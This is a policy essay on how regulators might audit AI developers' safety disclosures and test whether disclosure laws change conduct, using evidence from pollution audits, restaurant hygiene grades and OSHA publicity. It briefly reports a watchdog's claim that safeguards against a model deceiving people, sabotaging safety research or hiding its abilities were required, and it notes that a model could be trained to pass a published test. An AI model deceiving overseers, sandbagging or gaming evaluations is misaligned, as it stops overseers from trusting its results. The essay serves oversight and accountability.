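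The EU relies on officials to check what companies file. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a company for refusing these demands or for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The fines are on the same scale as those for a missing training summary.

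In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, voluntarily committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly audits | Regular, and not dependent on a scandal | An auditor that wants to be rehired may be lenient |
| SB 813: approved private verifiers | Gives developers a reason to take part | Developers may pick the easiest verifier, and victims may find it harder to sue |
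| AB 1405: register of auditors | Readers can look up who an auditor is | Registration doesn't prove competence |
| EU: official powers | The company can't choose the inspector or refuse entry without risking a fine | Depends on the AI Office having enough experts |
| Embedded evaluators | Could see internal models and daily work | The developer can change the terms or end the arrangement |

The conflict of interest in the first row is serious, but there is good evidence on how to reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent were. In a randomised experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some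 plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

AI audits are harder to repeat than chimney measurements, but Illinois or any other state could copy the first two changes by having developers pay into a fund and letting the agency choose the auditor. With only a few large developers, the agency might have to rotate auditors instead of choosing them at random, and it would need to check that none had recently worked for the company being audited.

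### What an auditor should tell the public

An audit that only the developer and the agency can read may improve the developer's conduct, but it doesn't help a bank or a reporter. A public statement such as "The company complied with its framework in all material respects" isn't much better, because a developer with a weak framework could easily earn it and readers might take it to mean that the model is safe.

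Here is an invented statement about the record for Model A:

> We checked the biological-weapon record for Model A, version 2.1, from 1 to 26 March 2027. The agency chose us, and the developer paid into the fund that paid us. We regraded 60 of the developer's 1,000 test transcripts, chosen at random, and agreed with every grade. The developer reported that it skipped one review, and we confirmed this. It didn't let us test the version without safeguards, so we can't confirm that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. We did not judge whether the threshold was sensible. The developer could correct factual errors in this statement but could not change our conclusions.

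A reader learns what the auditor checked, what it could not check and who might have influenced it. She can also use the sample size to judge how much to trust the result. If the auditor finds no wrong grades in 60 randomly chosen transcripts, nearly 50 of the 1,000 transcripts could still be wrongly graded, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An auditor that checked only 10 could also report that it agreed with every grade, but more than 250 could be wrong.

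The auditor's statement should report a refusal of access even if the developer had a good reason for refusing. If auditors had to leave refusals out, a developer could give access only to whatever made it look good.

### Whether unchecked disclosure is for show

Some critics think disclosure laws mainly help companies look responsible. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who calls this "transparency-washing" because the disclosures create an illusion of change and serve large technology companies. This criticism applies fairly well to AB 2013, since developers have given vague answers and nobody is specifically assigned to check them. It also applies to any claim about an internal model that no outsider has examined.

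This criticism is less fair to the rest of SB 53, because the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework or making a false claim, and outsiders can test some claims about released models. But these threats are credible only if someone checks whether developers follow their frameworks and make accurate claims, and so far no one is required to do so.

Looking would be much easier than it was for food. The FDA faced hundreds of thousands of claims on products, while California has only a few large frontier developers. Suppose an agency picked 20 factual claims at random from each developer's filings every year and asked for the evidence. If 10 per cent of a developer's claims were false, and the evidence always exposed a false claim, the agency would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one:

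1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only 2 per cent of claims were false, the chance of finding at least one would be about 33 per cent, so an agency should also check the claims that matter most. Random checks on eight developers would total 160 a year. Hiring people who can understand the evidence would be harder because, as Shen and colleagues note, governments have few AI experts.

### Checking a compute figure

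Compute is one of the easier claims to check, because using chips leaves records with other companies. Take the earlier example of 100,000 chips that run for 90 days and use about 363 million kilowatt-hours, including cooling. Suppose the developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. An auditor could start from the electricity bill. At 1.68 kilowatts per chip with overheads, the bill implies 216 million chip-hours, and at 10^15 operations a second the chips could have performed up to 7.8 × 10^26 operations:

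9 × 10^25 ÷ 7.8 × 10^26 ≈ 12%

Training usually runs at a much higher share of the chips' peak speed. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as using most of the chips to serve customers, but the auditor would know to ask for the logs that record which job ran on which chip.

An auditor can use chip purchases and cloud bills as further checks. Purchase records set an upper limit on how many of its own chips a developer could have used, and cloud bills show how many it rented and for how long. To hide a large run, a developer would have to make all these records agree, including those held by its suppliers. The checks are weaker for a company such as Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, so its auditor would have to rely more on electricity bills and internal logs. None of the records would reveal a data centre that the auditor didn't know about, so the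 developer should have to sign a list of every site it uses.

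## Finding out whether the disclosures are used and change conduct

An accurate, audited filing can still make no difference. To judge a disclosure law, an agency has to find out whether anyone outside the companies uses the disclosures and whether the companies change their behavior. These are the middle and end of the action cycle, and either can happen without the other. Reporters might quote system cards every week without developers changing what they do, or a developer might run an extra test because it fears criticism, even if no critic ever reads the result.

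### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The most famous evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades after hygiene inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. It had inspected restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported three changes:

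- Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent.
- Restaurants with an A took about 5 per cent more revenue than those with a B. Before the grades, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores at all.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

The fall in illness suggested that scores had risen because kitchens were cleaner, and not only because inspectors had become more lenient.

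*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the fall in illness probably had another cause. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995. Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994, so they were already falling when grading began. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

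Outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness and other digestive illness were moving in opposite directions, but the original method also assumed that they followed the same trend. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original calculation gives a fall in foodborne illness of about 24 per cent in Los Angeles, and the corrected one a rise of about 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change.

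Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. Admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California, and Jin and Leslie suggested that the grades might also have influenced neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that this would require an immediate effect across 55,000 square miles, while investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch. The egg-related outbreak is the better explanation, because the decline began years before the grades were introduced.

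### When nearly every restaurant gets an A

Other research makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined restaurant grading in San Diego, where an A requires 90 points. In the latest inspections, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 and only two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but a gap that sharp suggests inspectors were rounding up.

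Los Angeles had the same problem. Makofske's *Mandatory Disclosure, Discontinuous Penalties, and Inspector Behavior* describes a "dubious bunching" of scores at 90 there. Inspectors could deduct either two or four points for some violations, depending on severity, which gave them room to be generous. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020), which covers 336,208 inspections in Los Angeles, links inflated grades to repeated contact between inspectors and restaurateurs. That is another reason to rotate AI developers' auditors.

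San Diego's restaurant inspection scores were more informative than its letter grades. Two restaurants could both display an A when one had scored below 95 and the other had scored 95 or more. The first had a 47 per cent chance of scoring 95 or more at its next inspection, and the second had an 80 per cent chance.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding on revenue and offer no evidence against it. Scores did rise, but without the fall in illness there is much less reason to believe that kitchens became cleaner. The 20 per cent figure should not be used to justify a disclosure law.

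Restaurant grades may still have reduced illness in New York City. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced grades. Ho found no discernible effect on illness there, but he was writing only two years after grading began. The later study has more data, although the fall may be due to some other change that happened in the city and not in the rest of the state.

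### What investors and reporters did with pollution figures

Share prices can show whether disclosed information was new to anyone. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), studied the first release of figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. He found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company's pollution the more it had reported. To measure investors' reaction, he used the abnormal return:

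Abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

If a share that normally moves with the market rises by 0.6 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.4 per cent. The companies in Hamilton's study lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out.

This is good evidence that people used the disclosures, but it doesn't show that anyone polluted less. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied that question in *Information as Regulation* (1997) and found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

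In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' filings with measurements from government air monitors. The companies had reported large drops in lead and nitric acid emissions, but the monitors showed no similar fall. Anyone who judged the law by the filings alone would have overestimated its success.

Share prices would be less useful for AI. A company without listed shares has no daily price, and one system card is unlikely to move the price of a company as large as Google.

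### How one press release affected other workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity changes conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

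He looked at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. In his 2017 draft, he reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at those within five kilometres. This was a fall of 73 per cent, which implies a drop from about 2.3 to 0.6. Serious accidents also became less common, so employers weren't merely getting better at passing inspections.

The published study estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft estimated 40 or more, so the number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

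The effect depended on who could respond. In the draft, employers improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson added that compliance improved more in areas with strong local newspapers. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they can easily find other jobs, which may give them similar power.

OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, which is much more threatening to a company than a transparency report it writes about itself. The nearest equivalents for AI would be a fine from California's attorney general or an auditor's statement that a developer had skipped a review. Even then, the effect on other companies might be small, because the few AI developers already watch each other closely and would learn less from the news than local employers did from OSHA's announcements.

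### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's release with the company's framework. It alleged that a "high" rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI would also violate SB 53 if it failed to follow its own framework.

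Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from tests and internal experts' assessments that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, although it also said it had no definitive way to measure it.

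Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The case is good evidence that outsiders use the documents, since a small group needed only days and two public documents to make a specific allegation. It is not yet evidence that the documents change conduct, because OpenAI defended the release. The documents also couldn't settle the dispute, which was about whether one condition or two had to be met before the safeguards were required, and about an ability that nobody could measure well. A form that made developers state the exact trigger for each safeguard would have settled at least the first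 point.

### Other changes that outsiders might claim credit for

In February 2025, before any of these laws applied, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published the new version in August. The criticism may have helped prompt the release, but the EU's duties had also just taken effect.

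In two cases described earlier, action followed outside scrutiny but may have had another cause. Anthropic strengthened its Opus models' biological safeguards after thezvi questioned them, but it may have been responding to a more capable model. The AI Office wrote to companies about missing training summaries after AI Accountability Lab had listed the gaps, but the Office had only just gained the power to enforce the duty to publish them.

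Companies' public positions are also a poor guide to whether disclosures change their conduct. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. The obvious reason for the change was the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier, but one expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

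### Too few developers for the usual test

Economists usually test a law by comparing those it covers with those it doesn't, as the mine-safety study did with mines. With fewer than ten developers, this comparison can fail to detect an effect even if the law works perfectly.

Suppose the law covers five developers and exempts a sixth, and all five improve more than the sixth. If the law had no effect and each developer were equally likely to improve least, the exempt one would do so one time in six, or 17 per cent of the time. So even the result most favourable to the law would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. With three exempt developers instead of one, any of 56 groups of three could improve least, so the most favourable result would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the exempt developers would probably be smaller and have weaker models,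 which could explain the difference.

Comparing the five with their own past is no better. If each were equally likely to improve or get worse, all five would improve by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, but this calculation assumes that they act independently. One event, such as the Hugging Face attack, could make all five tighten their security in the same month.

The restaurant studies also show the danger of judging a disclosure law by rare events. Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions for foodborne illness. In their simulations, the original method found a nonexistent effect at least 22 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Better methods avoided these false alarms but could miss a large real effect. Serious AI incidents are rarer still, so a year without one after a new law would prove very little about whether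 the law worked.

### What to count instead

An agency can learn more by recording how people use the disclosures and what happens next.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and searches | Server records, plus an optional question about the reader's purpose | Automated programs can account for most of the traffic |
| News stories and research papers | Search for the permanent number of each filing, and for quotations from it | A story may repeat the company's summary without checking anything |
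| Questions from officials | Ask legislators and regulators to cite the filing they are asking about | Officials may ask for show and ignore the answer |
| Errors corrected | The database's own list of corrections, with who found each one | More corrections may mean worse filings or more careful readers |
| Commitments changed | Compare each version of a framework with the last | A developer may be weakening a promise |

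Download counts need the most care because they can understate how many people a disclosure reaches. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald studied server records for American company accounts and found that, excluding automated traffic, investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times in total on the day it came out and the day after. But those accounts also reach people through newspapers, analysts and commercial databases, and one reporter's download can inform many readers.

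Corrections to a disclosure database are a useful sign that people are using it. Official pollution figures still contained serious errors when ProPublica checked them with the factories. If nobody has corrected an AI database after two years, it is more likely that nobody is checking the filings than that they are all correct.

The measures also need a baseline. New York could count how often people cite developers' frameworks now, before the first disclosure statements arrive in January 2027. Without that count, it couldn't tell whether its portal had increased use of the frameworks.

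### Tracing a change back to a reader

When a developer changes its conduct, an agency can investigate the cause as a historian would. Suppose a reporter points out in March that a developer has no rule for testing models it uses only internally, and the developer adds one in May. The timing is weak evidence that the story led to the change. The case is stronger if the new rule fills exactly the gap the reporter identified, if rivals that weren't criticized made no such change, and if internal emails or former staff confirm that managers discussed the story. The developer's published justification also helps, although a company may prefer to say that it had already planned the change.

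The investigator should look just as hard for cases where nothing changed. If reporters found 20 broken promises and developers acted on three, listing only those three would make the law look far more effective than it was.

A state could also run an experiment that randomizes commitments instead of companies. Suppose eight developers' frameworks contain 200 specific commitments. The agency picks 100 at random and announces that it will publish a check of each one in six months. It then checks all 200, using assessors who don't know which ones it announced. If developers would normally keep half of their commitments, the agency could usually detect a rise to about 70 per cent among the announced ones, by the formula used earlier for testing pages.

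The experiment has two weaknesses. A developer's commitments are not independent, because one good compliance manager may oversee all of them. Developers might also get better at keeping commitments that weren't on the list, just as OSHA's press releases improved workplaces they didn't mention. That would be good, but it would make the announcement look less effective than it was.

### Signs that a disclosure law is failing

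If nearly all the readers are lawyers and the companies themselves, the filings have become a way to manage legal risk. Suppose a database records 40,000 downloads in a year. Automated programs made 36,000 of them, and AI developers and law firms made 3,700 of the remaining 4,000. The agency should then ask reporters and researchers what they tried to find and why they gave up. A few may be getting copies elsewhere, so the agency should check for citations of the filings before concluding that nobody else is interested.

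Filings that converge on the same wording are another warning. An agency can measure this by calculating the share of sentences in each framework that also appear, almost word for word, in a rival's. It should ignore quotations from the law and the fixed answers on a form, which are supposed to match. If the share rises from 5 to 60 per cent in three years, developers are probably copying whatever their lawyers consider safe. They may occasionally be copying a good practice, but descriptions of good practices tend to include details that are hard to copy unless they are true, such as "Evaluator B tested the model for three weeks".

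The most misleading sign of progress is a score that rises while practice stays the same, as San Diego's grades may have. An AI developer could train a model to pass a published test, or reword its framework to earn a point on a transparency index. To catch this, the agency needs at least one measure that developers can't prepare for, such as a new set of test questions each year or reports from the victims of incidents. If a developer's results improve every year on the published test but not on the new questions, the agency should stop using the published test to measure progress.

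Low use alone is not a reason to delete a field. In most years, nobody might look at the date on which a developer last changed a threshold. But if a developer loosens a threshold a week before a release and one reporter notices, that could justify having collected the date from every company.
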